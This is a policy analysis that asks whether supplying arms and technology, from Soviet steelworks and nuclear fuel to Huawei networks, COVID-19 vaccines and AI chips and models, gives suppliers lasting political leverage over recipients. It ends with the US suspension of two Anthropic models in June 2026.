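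The Stimson Center points out that officials contradict themselves when they claim both that arms sales give the United States leverage and that a refused buyer will go straight to a rival. Sales give little leverage if the buyer can easily replace American weapons, and a buyer that can't replace them is unlikely to switch quickly. Officials could answer that switching is slow but possible, so a brief suspension is fairly safe but a long embargo could drive the buyer to a rival. They could also say that a sale is worthwhile because it denies a rival the customer. That is a reasonable goal, but it is different from gaining the buyer's political alignment.

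Pakistan's experience partly supports the officials' view. It found another seller in China, but Chinese weapons took decades to become comparable to American ones. The Stimson Center finds that Pakistan's arms imports from China rose when the United States suspended supplies. For most of the Cold War the Chinese weapons were less advanced, and Pakistan bought very little from the Soviet Union, the only other country that could match American technology. By 2021–25 China was supplying 80 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports. Pakistan still values its American F-16s and has made narrow concessions to keep them flying.

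The newest figures from George and colleagues show who supplies four countries that have had serious disputes with a major arms supplier.

| Buyer | Largest suppliers, 2021–25 (share of arms imports) | Change in total arms imports since 2016–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | France 39%, Germany 30%, Italy 18% | −51% |
| India | Russia 40%, France 29%, Israel 15% | −4% |
| Pakistan | China 80%, Turkey 7%, Netherlands 5% | +66% |
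| Turkey | Germany 31%, Spain 29%, Italy 19% | −10% |

Of Pakistan, Egypt and Turkey, only Pakistan now depends mainly on China, America's chief rival, for arms. The leading suppliers of the other two are all American allies, so a change of supplier harms the United States less than the officials' argument implies. American threats may also be less effective as a result, unless those allies refuse to sell as well.

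### Turkey buys Russian missiles

Turkey has belonged to NATO since 1952 and built its armed forces around American equipment. In 1975 Congress imposed an arms embargo after Turkey occupied part of Cyprus. Turkish troops were still there when the embargo ended in 1978. The embargo led Turkey to invest in its own arms industry. According to the Stimson Center, the imported share of its defence equipment has since fallen from 70 to 30 per cent. Turkey's arms exports more than doubled between 2016–20 and 2021–25.

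Turkey bought S-400 air defence missiles from Russia despite American objections, even though it had a great deal to lose. The United States responded in 2019 by expelling it from the F-35 programme, in which several countries were jointly producing an advanced fighter. Turkey's dependence on American arms had more effect after the purchase. As of early 2023, Turkey had not activated the missiles, partly because it feared further sanctions, and was asking for new American F-16s. It threatened to buy Russian jets instead, but many observers thought it was bluffing because it already had so many F-16s and the facilities to maintain them.

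Turkey's F-16 request also shows that both sides can have leverage. Turkey had been delaying Sweden's entry into NATO since 2022. In January 2024 its parliament approved Sweden's membership, and within days the US government approved the F-16 sale. Each side got a specific concession from the other, but Turkey's broader foreign policy did not change. The Stimson Center found it hard to identify any general influence from American arms, given Turkey's closer ties with Moscow, its operations in Syria and its disputes with other NATO members.

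### Egypt changes sides

Soviet arms sales to Egypt did not give Moscow control over Egyptian politics, even at their height. In 1955 Egypt agreed to buy Soviet-bloc weapons through Czechoslovakia after failing to get what it wanted from Western governments. The Soviet Union became its main supplier, but President Gamal Abdel Nasser remained formally non-aligned and jailed Egyptian communists.

Anwar Sadat, who succeeded Nasser in 1970, ordered thousands of Soviet military advisers to leave Egypt in 1972, partly because Moscow was withholding weapons he wanted for a war with Israel. He had no other major supplier at the time. The Soviet Union responded by sending more arms, and Egypt used Soviet weapons in the 1973 war. Egypt ended its friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1976 and signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979, after which the United States became its main military patron.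 Mehrl found that arms orders usually survive a change of leader, which makes Egypt's switch unusual.

Egypt's relationship with Moscow had lasted 17 years when Sadat expelled the Soviet advisers. It ended mainly because Sadat wanted to recover the Sinai peninsula from Israel and only Washington had enough influence with the Israelis to help him, rather than because the United States offered better arms. Egypt changed its political direction before it changed its weapons, even though its Soviet equipment then lacked parts for years. Simply comparing arms supplies with alignment could easily give the mistaken impression that American weapons had won Egypt over.

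Egypt has kept the peace with Israel through Sadat's assassination in 1981, the revolution of 2011 and the military takeover of 2013. American military aid has probably helped, though Egypt has its own reasons to avoid another war. The aid has not produced broader agreement. In the late 1980s Egypt was among the largest recipients of American aid, yet it voted with the United States less often. After the 2013 takeover, the Obama administration suspended important parts of its military aid. It restored them within two years, citing a growing insurgency linked to Islamic State, although repression had continued. The United States needed Egypt too much to keep up the pressure, as it had with Pakistan in the 1980s.

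### India buys less from Russia and still abstains

India abstained when the General Assembly voted in 2022 and 2023 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, and analysts often point to its dependence on Russian weapons as a reason. Good Authority, a political science website, found that nearly 90 per cent of countries that imported more arms from the United States than from Russia supported Ukraine in the 2023 vote, compared with less than 20 per cent of those that received more from Russia. But the selection problem applies here too, since countries that buy Russian arms tend to be close to Russia in other ways that could explain their votes.

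India has been buying less from Russia. According to George and colleagues, Russia supplied 70 per cent of its arms imports in 2011–15, 51 per cent over the next five years and only 40 per cent in 2021–25. If current purchases determined votes, India should have become more willing to oppose Russia. Its abstentions could still reflect dependence, because India also has to maintain the Russian weapons it bought years ago, and import figures cover only new deliveries.

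Russia's share of a country's arsenal can fall much more slowly than its share of the country's new weapons purchases. As a simplified example, suppose 70 per cent of the arsenal is Russian and the country replaces 4 per cent of its weapons each year, retiring Russian and other equipment at the same rate. If Russia supplies 51 per cent of the replacements for the first five years and 40 per cent for the next five, Russian weapons still make up about 62 per cent of the arsenal after ten years.

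Owning Soviet-designed weapons does not by itself determine a country's policy. Poland still had Soviet-designed tanks and jets when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it sent many of them to the Ukrainians. As a NATO member it had other protection, and its own factories could service some of the equipment. India has no comparable alliance. It has a long tradition of non-alignment, buys Russian oil and does not want Russia to move even closer to China. Any of these could explain an abstention even if India did not depend on Russian arms.

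Russia also has reason to be careful with India, which took 48 per cent of Russian arms exports in 2021–25. If Moscow withheld parts to punish a vote, it would risk losing its largest customer. India's future votes could help separate these explanations. If India avoids voting against Moscow because it needs Russian parts, it should become more willing to vote that way as the old weapons leave service, even if it keeps buying Russian oil.

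## Has technology transfer kept recipients close to their suppliers?

A country that buys fighter jets may need their maker for thirty years, much longer than a country learning to make steel may need its supplier's help. Learning to make steel is good for the recipient's economy, but the supplier could lose influence once its help is no longer needed. Suppliers of civilian technology have both provided products and taught countries to make their own. The Soviet Union taught China heavy industry, the United States and Russia exported nuclear reactors that run on imported fuel, Chinese companies built telecoms networks across Africa and Asia, and several powers offered COVID-19 vaccines at the same time in 2021.

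### Soviet factories and a broken alliance

China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance treaty in February 1950, a few months after the Chinese Communists took power. Over the next decade the Soviet Union helped China build steelworks, coal mines, power stations and machinery plants, many of them copies of Soviet ones. The programme became known as the 156 Projects, though the two governments eventually agreed on 139. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, put the programme's value at 45.7 per cent of China's 1949 GDP.

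The Soviet Union gave China no grants and charged it world market prices for machinery. It lent China $300 million, a tenth of what China had asked for. But it shared knowledge generously. More than 5,000 Soviet technical staff worked in China between 1952 and 1959. They taught engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and showed supervisors how to plan production and control quality.

Moscow used technology transfers throughout the Cold War to limit American influence. It wanted China to be a strong communist ally and did not try to keep it dependent on Soviet factories. A historian whom Giorcelli and Li quote thought the Soviet machinery would let China run complete production lines of its own. A supplier interested mainly in leverage would have held back some essential part.

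The alliance was strong at first, and China fought the United States in Korea with Soviet weapons. By the late 1950s Mao Zedong and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev were quarrelling over ideology, Khrushchev's attempts to ease tension with Washington, and control of joint military projects. In July 1960 the Soviet Union abruptly recalled its experts, who took their technical documents with them. It also stopped sending machinery.

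This did not bring China back into line. China hurried to repay its Soviet debts, although it could have taken ten years. In 1964 it tested a nuclear bomb that Soviet specialists had helped it begin to develop. The two armies fought on their border in 1969, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. We can't trace the change through UN votes, because the People's Republic did not take China's seat until 1971, but these choices leave little doubt that it happened. The alliance had worked for about ten years, though the treaty formally remained in force until 1980.

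The technology's effect lasted much longer, at least where Soviet experts had time to explain it. Deliveries to the 304 plants in the steel projects ran late for reasons mostly unrelated to the plants. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment in the Soviet Union, and translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. When the Soviet Union ended its help, 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither and were still using old Chinese equipment.

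Three Chinese plants that were meant to copy the same Soviet blast furnace works in Volgograd ended up very different. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. Soviet experts trained workers at Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. A Western researcher who visited in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he saw modern equipment, workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and an enormous amount of scrap.

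Giorcelli and Li followed the plants for four decades. For about six years, those that had received only machinery did better than those that had received nothing. Their lead then shrank and was no longer detectable after 20 years. Plants that had also received training were about 20 per cent ahead of the machinery-only plants within 20 years and about 50 per cent ahead after 40. They developed new ways of making steel and replaced the Soviet machines when these became obsolete. After China opened to trade in 1978, they also exported more high-quality steel to the West, so Soviet training helped China trade with the Soviet Union's rivals.

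These findings depend on the delays being accidental, and the evidence that they were is fairly good. The three groups of plants were similar and on similar trends before the Soviet help arrived. Managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate their output, but the factories that received the steel could check the quantities. The Chinese government also had little reason to overstate the Soviet contribution after 1960.

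The study cannot show that training weakened the alliance, because trained and untrained plants belonged to the same country and broke with Moscow together. China was also unusually large, and its leader wanted to lead the communist world, so a smaller country might have given in when the experts left. But Albania, which was far smaller, also broke with its supplier, China. It had sided with Beijing after the Sino-Soviet split and received more aid than China could comfortably afford. The two fell out in 1978, after China had begun to mend relations with the United States and Albania refused to follow.

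### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries with nuclear technology share its civilian uses. Under Atoms for Peace, the programme that followed, the United States supplied many countries with research reactors and fuel and trained their scientists. Recipients promised to use the help only for peaceful purposes.

Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance* that governments supply civil nuclear technology for much the same reasons that they give foreign aid, such as to improve relations with allies, limit their adversaries' influence or gain better access to oil. In related work, he tested such motives on more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also favoured other democracies. Most customers were therefore probably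 friendly before the first shipment, so the selection problem applies to reactors too.

The technology has also sometimes outlasted the friendship. American nuclear help to Iran began in 1957 and ended with the revolution of 1979. Iran kept the research reactor and the scientists who had trained abroad, and later built a nuclear programme that the United States spent decades trying to restrain. A supplier cannot take back training once it has given it, and Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* finds that even help that looks innocuous, such as training nuclear scientists, makes nuclear weapons more likely to spread.

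### India after the 1974 test

Canada supplied India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised both countries that it would use their help peacefully. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, India could claim it had exploded a "peaceful nuclear device" because international inspectors had no access to CIRUS.

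The American company General Electric had also built a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, with two 210-megawatt reactors that began commercial operation in 1969. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply their enriched uranium until 1993. India could not make enough of this fuel itself, so Washington had a clear opportunity to use its power to interrupt supply.

In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India refused such inspections, and American officials spent several years trying to resolve the dispute. President Carter still approved a fuel shipment in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made him reluctant to antagonise India, and the Senate upheld his decision 48 to 46.

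Business India (1993) reported that the embargo on spare parts forced Tarapur's operators to reduce each reactor's output from 210 to 160 megawatts, a loss of 24 per cent. But India had about 30,000 megawatts of generating capacity around 1980, and Tarapur provided less than 2 per cent of it. In terms of the bargaining condition, the most India could lose from the embargo was small compared with what it would lose by giving up its freedom to build nuclear weapons.

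India also had leverage, because Tarapur's used fuel contained plutonium. Indian officials argued that India would be free to extract it if the United States broke the agreement. Washington therefore had an interest in another country supplying the fuel. P. V. Narasimha Rao, India's foreign minister, told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of parliament, that the Americans had proposed France as a substitute supplier that July. French fuel arrived in 1983.

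Some American critics thought Washington was wasting its remaining influence. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* brief argued that the United States should suspend deliveries through France until India promised to meet its obligations. Washington would lose the power to suspend them when the agreement ended in 1993, and India considered itself free to use the plutonium as it liked after that.

France stopped supplying uranium to India in 1993. Some officials in India's atomic energy department saw the decision as a ploy to make India sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). India did not sign, but China supplied fuel for Tarapur in 1995. Russia began doing so in 2001, even though India had tested more nuclear weapons in 1998.

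The United States had worked hard to prevent this kind of substitution. It created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, in response to the 1974 test. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) describes the trouble Washington had restraining even its allies France and West Germany, which had their own commercial interests.

Washington eventually changed its position more than India did. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* reports that in July 2005 President Bush offered to seek full civil nuclear cooperation as part of a broader partnership. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its military ones closed. The restrictions had probably slowed India's weapons programme, which had some value to the United States. But in thirty years they had not changed India's policy on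 nuclear weapons, and relations improved only after Washington eased its demands.

### Russia's reactors and the war in Ukraine

Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, now sells reactors with much longer commitments attached. For Egypt's El Dabaa plant, Russia lent $25 billion, and Rosatom agreed to train the staff, help run the plant for its first ten years and supply fuel for its whole life, which for a modern reactor can be sixty years. If a continuing service keeps a recipient politically close, Rosatom's customers should be among the countries most reluctant to oppose Russia.

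Rosatom has foreign orders in 54 countries and values them at more than $139 billion over ten years, though the real figure is probably lower. In *Russian nuclear energy diplomacy and its implications for energy security*, Szulecki and Overland (2023) classified these countries by how heavily each depends on Russia. They expected the invasion of Ukraine to damage Rosatom in Europe but thought its position elsewhere could remain strong. It has remained strong, and in *Nuclear energy and international relations*, Siddi and Silvan find that Rosatom kept the world's largest portfolio of international orders despite the war and Western sanctions.

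The customers' votes are less encouraging for Moscow. On 2 March 2022 the General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, according to bne IntelliNews' *UN General Assembly overwhelmingly votes to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine*. The table covers the countries outside Russia that then ran Russian-designed power reactors, and three others that had ordered their first.

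| Countries | Condemned the invasion | Abstained | Voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Russian-designed reactors, in the EU or at war with Russia | Bulgaria, Czechia, Finland, Hungary, Slovakia, Ukraine | None | None |
| Running Russian-designed reactors, all others | None | Armenia, China, India, Iran | Belarus |
| First Russian power reactors ordered or under construction | Egypt, Turkey | Bangladesh | None |

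Eight of these 14 countries, or 57 per cent, condemned the invasion, compared with 73 per cent of all UN members. Other ties to Russia account for most of the gap. Belarus was hosting Russian troops, Armenia was in a military alliance with Moscow, and India bought Russian arms. Bangladesh abstained, but so did Pakistan and Sri Lanka, which had no Russian reactors. Egypt voted the same way as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and every EU member with Russian-designed reactors voted with the rest of the EU.

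Fourteen countries are too few to rule out a modest effect, and Egypt, Turkey and Bangladesh did not yet need Russian fuel. Changes in one country's votes are more informative. Bangladesh abstained in March 2022, condemned Russia's annexations of Ukrainian territory that October and abstained again in February 2023. Russia was building Bangladesh's reactors throughout. Hungary condemned the invasion in March 2022 and, as The Jerusalem Post's *The UN condemned Russia* noted, the annexations in October. In February 2025 it voted with the United States against a resolution condemning Russia. Hungary's contract for new Russian reactors dated from 2014, so the contract cannot explain the change.

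Because Western countries relied on Russian uranium and nuclear fuel, they left the nuclear sector out of their early sanctions while punishing much of the rest of the Russian economy. A government can evidently protect a service it needs while opposing the supplier on almost everything else. Siddi notes that geopolitical tension has since made Russian nuclear supplies seem riskier to Western buyers.

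### Huawei networks and the rules of the internet

Chinese telecoms equipment makes a recipient more dependent on its supplier than a factory does, but less than a fuel contract does. The recipient owns its masts and cables, and local engineers can run much of the network, but the network still needs software updates, spare parts and compatible new equipment. Since 2015 the Chinese government has promoted such projects as part of its Digital Silk Road, which also covers data centres, satellites and surveillance systems.

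China also wants other governments to accept "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state should decide how to run and regulate the internet in its territory. Support for this principle should be easier to win than a vote on Ukraine, because it concerns the same technology as the equipment China supplies and many governments would like more control over the internet anyway.

In *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance*, Tugendhat and Voo (2021) looked for a link between Chinese loans and this kind of support. They collected data on 90 technology loans to African governments and companies between 2000 and 2019, then examined the reaction to New IP, a set of proposals for a new basic internet protocol. Huawei, other Chinese organisations and a Chinese ministry submitted the proposals to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency where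 each country has one vote. American and European governments objected that the proposals were unproven and that another body was already responsible for internet protocols. Other critics feared that New IP would allow more central control over users.

In July 2020, ten African countries jointly supported New IP in the ITU's study group on future networks. Eight of the ten had received Chinese technology loans, but many more borrowers took no position. Ethiopia, which had borrowed just over $3.5 billion, more than any other African country, did not sign. Tugendhat and Voo conclude that loans had very little relationship to support.

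The study's own figures are more consistent with a relationship than this suggests. About a quarter of the just over 30 African borrowers it names signed, compared with fewer than one in ten of the continent's other countries. With only ten signatories, that gap could be chance, and the selection problem would also produce it. Poorer countries borrow more from China and tend to agree with it more often at the UN, with or without a loan. Governments that want tight control over the internet may prefer both Chinese equipment and Chinese rules.

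The study does not solve this problem and makes no causal claims. In a policy brief on the same research, Tugendhat and Voo suggest that China may have persuaded African officials by other diplomatic means, or that New IP suited some governments' domestic politics. The loans are also an imperfect measure of Huawei's presence, since large mobile operators can buy its equipment without Chinese credit.

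The timing of the loans doesn't suggest a campaign to buy support either. Lending for these projects fell from an average of about $600 million a year from 2000 to 2014 to about $435 million a year from 2015 to 2018, after China had launched the Digital Silk Road. New IP did not get the consensus it needed at the ITU.

Hungerland and Chan (2021) see more political benefit for China. In *Assessing China's Digital Silk Road*, they study Huawei's work in Nigeria and argue that the Chinese government encourages its companies to build foreign networks because this brings China security benefits. Nigeria was one of the ten countries that supported New IP, but this one case is not enough to tell whether it would have done so if it had used Swedish equipment. China could also gain the benefits Hungerland and Chan describe without any change in Nigerian foreign policy.

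Malaysia bought 5G equipment from both Western and Chinese suppliers without having to join either side. It chose the Swedish company Ericsson for its first 5G network. In May 2023, news broke that American and EU diplomats had warned it against letting Huawei help build a second one. *China's Digital Silk Road and Malaysia's Technological Neutrality* (Carrozza and Bruni, 2023) presents Malaysia's approach as deliberate hedging by a government with choices of its own. The operator of the second network later chose Huawei and ZTE.

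A better test of Huawei's influence would take countries that bought a network because an old contract had expired, and compare how their votes changed after the purchase with how votes changed in countries that signed later. Without such a study, the evidence that Chinese networks change governments' foreign policy is weak, and the evidence that they don't is not much stronger.

### Vaccines, when everyone was selling

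COVID-19 vaccines were very scarce in early 2021. China, Russia, the United States, Britain and India had all developed or manufactured them. Recipients could not make most of these vaccines themselves, so a supplier could plausibly have asked for a lot in return. By June 2022, 1.9 billion doses of Chinese vaccine had gone abroad.

People who received a vaccine thought better of the country they believed had developed it. Barham, Daly and colleagues (2023), in *Vaccine Diplomacy*, surveyed the same people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru before and after mass vaccination began. They compared people in the same country who had become eligible at about the same time and had trusted the foreign governments equally at the start. Among these people, the vaccine each received depended largely on what the local clinic had in stock that day, so the study deals with the selection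 problem much better than most research on aid can.

On average, receiving a country's vaccine raised the share of people who trusted its government by 7 percentage points. Russia's vaccine had no detectable effect, while China's raised trust in the Chinese government from 35 to 45 per cent. That was still well below the 67 per cent of people who trusted the American government without having received an American vaccine.

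In a separate experiment, the researchers told people how many doses their country had received from each supplier. Trust in a government was 12 points higher among people who learned it had sent the most doses than among those who learned it had sent the fewest. The effect was strongest among people who thought the supplier wanted to stop the pandemic rather than gain influence.

The second survey took place only months after the first, so it can't show how long the goodwill lasted. Other evidence suggests that the suppliers' advantage was brief. Stronski's *In Mexico, the Window on Russia's Vaccine Diplomacy Is Closing* (2022) reported that enthusiasm for Russia's Sputnik V vaccine in Mexico had cooled by April 2022. China Observers' *Assessing China's Vaccine Diplomacy* describes falling demand for vaccines generally and less interest in China's in particular. Lower demand leaves a supplier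 with less to offer, though it doesn't show that recipients are less grateful.

Research on votes is weaker because suppliers chose where to send their doses. Zhu (2022) found in *Give but also take* that China donated 114 million doses to 92 countries between February 2021 and March 2022. It gave more to countries that already voted with it at the United Nations and to those that bought more Chinese vaccine, but not to those with more COVID-19 cases. *Political economy of vaccine distribution and China's Belt and Road Initiative* reports that countries hosting Chinese infrastructure projects also received more vaccine.

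The clearest statistical finding on Russia has the same problem. In PONARS Eurasia's *United We Stand With Russia*, the political scientist Mariya Omelicheva reports that countries that received Russian medical supplies in the first year of the pandemic were more likely to abstain or side with Moscow in votes on Ukraine in March and April 2022. But Russia chose which countries to supply, and those countries may already have been friendlier to it. The supplies were also mostly equipment, not vaccines.

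Kenya's and Gabon's votes on Ukraine show how quickly such support could disappear, if the vaccines had produced it at all. Both countries abstained in late January 2022, when the Security Council voted on whether to discuss Russia's military build-up around Ukraine. A panellist quoted in Cockerell's *Russia's vaccine diplomacy is eviscerated as Ukraine invasion rumbles on* called the abstentions "payback time" for Russian and Chinese vaccines. About a month later, both countries voted to condemn the invasion. Abstaining on whether to hold a meeting had few consequences for them, and by March the issue was far more serious.

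Withdrawing vaccines was no more effective at changing votes. Lithuania cancelled a donation of nearly half a million doses to Bangladesh after Bangladesh abstained in March 2022, according to Quartz's *Lithuania cancelled its vaccine donation to Bangladesh*. Bangladesh's later votes went both ways, and by then it had other sources of vaccine.

Suppliers seem to have done best when they wanted one specific thing and the recipient had no alternative. In early 2021 a Brazilian minister asked Huawei to help his country obtain Chinese vaccines, and within weeks the government published rules that let Huawei equipment into Brazil's 5G networks. Even this case is ambiguous, because President Trump, who had pressed Brazil to exclude the company, had just left office.

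Diplomatic recognition was a bigger prize. The Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that recognising Taipei made it harder for Paraguay and Nicaragua to get Chinese vaccines. Nicaragua switched to Beijing in December 2021, and Chinese doses arrived within days. Its president, Daniel Ortega, had other reasons to switch, since he had recognised Beijing in the 1980s and was facing new American sanctions. Paraguay had suffered severely in the pandemic but stayed with Taipei.

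### What a recipient can keep

India's reactors allow an unusually direct comparison between transferred knowledge and a continuing service, in this case fuel supply. Besides helping with CIRUS, Canada had helped India start building power reactors in Rajasthan that ran on natural uranium, which India could mine itself. After Canada ended its help following the 1974 test, Indian engineers, some trained in Canada and the United States, finished the second Rajasthan reactor on their own and then built a series of others to a similar design. But India continued to seek foreign fuel for its Tarapur reactors for decades.

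Canada had little leverage left once Indian engineers could build the reactors without it. The United States kept its leverage over Tarapur for longer but gained no major concession from it. India still depended on some suppliers after it learned to build the reactors. In the early 1980s, it left a finished reactor near Madras idle for two years until it had enough heavy water without conditions attached. Importing the heavy water would have meant accepting a restriction to peaceful use.

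A recipient can therefore own a machine and still depend on its maker. Tangshan had its Soviet furnace without the training, and its workers could operate it but not improve on it. A recipient has absorbed a technology when its own people can repair the equipment, obtain or make the supplies it needs, and eventually replace it with something better. Training contributes most to this ability, and a supplier that provides it gives up some of its power to interrupt the recipient's use of the technology. In return, the supplier may gain goodwill or a group of engineers who want to preserve the relationship, but neither kept China in the Soviet alliance.

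A supplier keeps its leverage while the recipient has no other source for a service it must go on buying, but this dependence does not always keep the recipient politically close. Ukraine began testing American fuel in its Soviet-designed reactors in 2005 and kept buying Russian fuel until after the invasion of 2022. Yet in 2014, when Russia still supplied nearly all of Ukraine's reactor fuel, Ukrainians removed a president friendly to Moscow and their new government signed an association agreement with the European Union.

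An AI offer can include both skills that a country keeps and supplies that it continues to need. Teaching its engineers to adapt a model they can download is closer to what Soviet experts did at Baotou, while giving access to a model in a foreign data centre is closer to supplying reactor fuel. But AI engineers may have less time than steelworkers did to learn to replace what they were given. A furnace could stay useful for twenty years, while an AI model may fall behind within months. Training in using chips also does not teach a country to manufacture them.

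## How much of the AI stack can a supplier withdraw, and what happens when it does?

One evening in June 2026, two American AI models stopped working for every customer worldwide because of a US government order. Washington has no comparable way to stop American chips already in foreign data centres, and no government can recall a model that people have downloaded. A supplier's power to interrupt access therefore depends on which parts of the stack a country has received and who operates them.

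### What the recipient keeps

The table compares six parts of an AI package. The speeds and costs are rough judgements.

| Part of the stack | Who controls it after delivery | How fast the supplier can cut it off | How soon it ages | Cost of replacing it | Closest past instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already delivered | The owner | Hardly at all, apart from repairs and software updates | Over several years | High | Delivered weapons, but with fewer spare parts |
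| Future chips and licences | The supplier's government | Days to months | A new generation arrives every year or two | High, because few companies make comparable chips | Follow-on arms sales |
| Data centres run by the supplier's cloud firms | The cloud company, on the host's territory | Hours to days | Over several years, if the company stops upgrading | High, because data, software and staff all have to move | A reactor with Russian operators |
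| Models reached over the internet | The developer, under its own government's laws | Hours | Within months | Low to moderate | Reactor fuel, but with no stock in hand |
| Models with published weights | Anyone with a copy | Not at all, though new versions may not come | Within months | Low | Factory blueprints |
| Applications and trained staff | The vendor controls online software, and the recipient keeps the skills | Hours for online software, never for skills | Months for software, years for skills | Moderate | Soviet training in Chinese steelworks |

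Chips that a country owns are the hardest part of the hardware to take back. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so an American cut-off would mainly stop new chips, repairs and updates, and the harm would build up slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, a country has 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power when Washington stops new sales. Each year a tenth of its remaining chips fail, and the world total doubles. After three years it still has 73 per cent of its chips (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), enough to keep most existing services running. But its share of the world's computing power has fallen to about 0.09 per cent (0.73 ÷ 2³), so it can't use the newest and largest models as widely as other countries do.

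Washington has much more power over future deliveries. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, while China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for export. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a supplier's power grows fastest as it approaches full control of an input, and the United States comes closest to that with advanced chips. But the terms of access can change quickly, and not always in the direction a partner would expect. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to sell certain chips to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

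A cloud company that runs a data centre abroad can lock out a customer within hours, because it manages the accounts and software. The host government has some protection, since it controls the land and electricity and can make a cut-off expensive for the company. But seizing the machines would not give it the software that turns them into a cloud service. Under Qatar's agreement with Washington, American companies will operate most of the permitted chips. Suppliers keep more control when they offer cloud access than when they sell chips, which is one reason some analysts want the United States to favour cloud access.

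Users of a model hosted by its developer have even less to fall back on, because they lose the model as soon as the developer closes access. A nuclear plant, by contrast, can run for months on the fuel already in its reactor, which gave India some time to look for another supplier for Tarapur.

A supplier can't easily withdraw model weights once it has published them. García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that governments can divide hardware between rival blocs but not software of this kind, because they would have to police every company and programmer who uses it. The developer keeps some legal rights. According to Bresnick, Moonshot requires companies that serve Kimi K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate with it. But Moonshot would struggle to enforce such a term against a foreign health ministry that runs a copy on its own machines.

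The skills of trained staff last longest. An engineer who learned to adapt one model can use most of that knowledge on another, much as the Chinese plants with Soviet training could later replace their Soviet machines.

### Chinese models on American chips

Bresnick names three American companies, Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, that serve Chinese models on American chips. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia helps companies run several Chinese models on its hardware. These arrangements bring Chinese developers users and revenue even though China can't supply the chips.

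Models are easier to replace than chips. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers that can run on any sufficiently powerful chips with suitable software. Applications usually send text to the model through an interface and get text back. Many providers accept requests in the same format, so a programmer may only need to change an address and a name to try another model. But much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to chips from Huawei or AMD can mean rewriting and retesting code that engineers have refined for years.

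Changing models can still be more work than managers expect. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the customer has to repeat its tests and safety checks. In a survey by Zapier, which sells tools for combining and replacing models, 27 per cent of business leaders said they relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. Pipeline, a trade publication, reports from the same survey that 89 per cent believed they could change vendors within a month. Yet of those who had tried, 58 per cent said the attempt failed or took far more effort than expected. Zapier has a commercial reason to emphasise the difficulty.

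Many companies avoid the problem by using several models from the start. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites research by the investment firm a16z in which 81 per cent of large companies ran at least three families of models. If such a company loses one model, it can send more work to the others. Governments can also use several models, which costs much less than maintaining two kinds of chips or two fleets of fighter jets.

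How useful this hedge is depends on how good the alternatives are. The best open-weight models can now replace the leading closed ones in many tasks. In June 2026, Anthropic tested whether other models could find the software vulnerabilities that had led Washington to restrict Fable 5. China's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The test was easy, since Anthropic's small, older Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration too. It shows that foreigners could get this particular ability elsewhere, but not that Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 in general.

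Moonshot has improved its models quickly since then. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the new model scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33 per cent, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training. The company published the weights in November. Some gap with American models remains. A government may accept a model a few months behind the best for translating documents or advising farmers, but not for defending its power grid against an attacker who has the newest one.

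### The suspension of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Some governments were already using Anthropic's most powerful technology. Rieger (2026) notes in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* that Canada had gained access to Mythos earlier that month.

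The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to end access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, described the order as the first export control to target specific AI models.

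Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that a nationality rule was impractical on a shared cloud service, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

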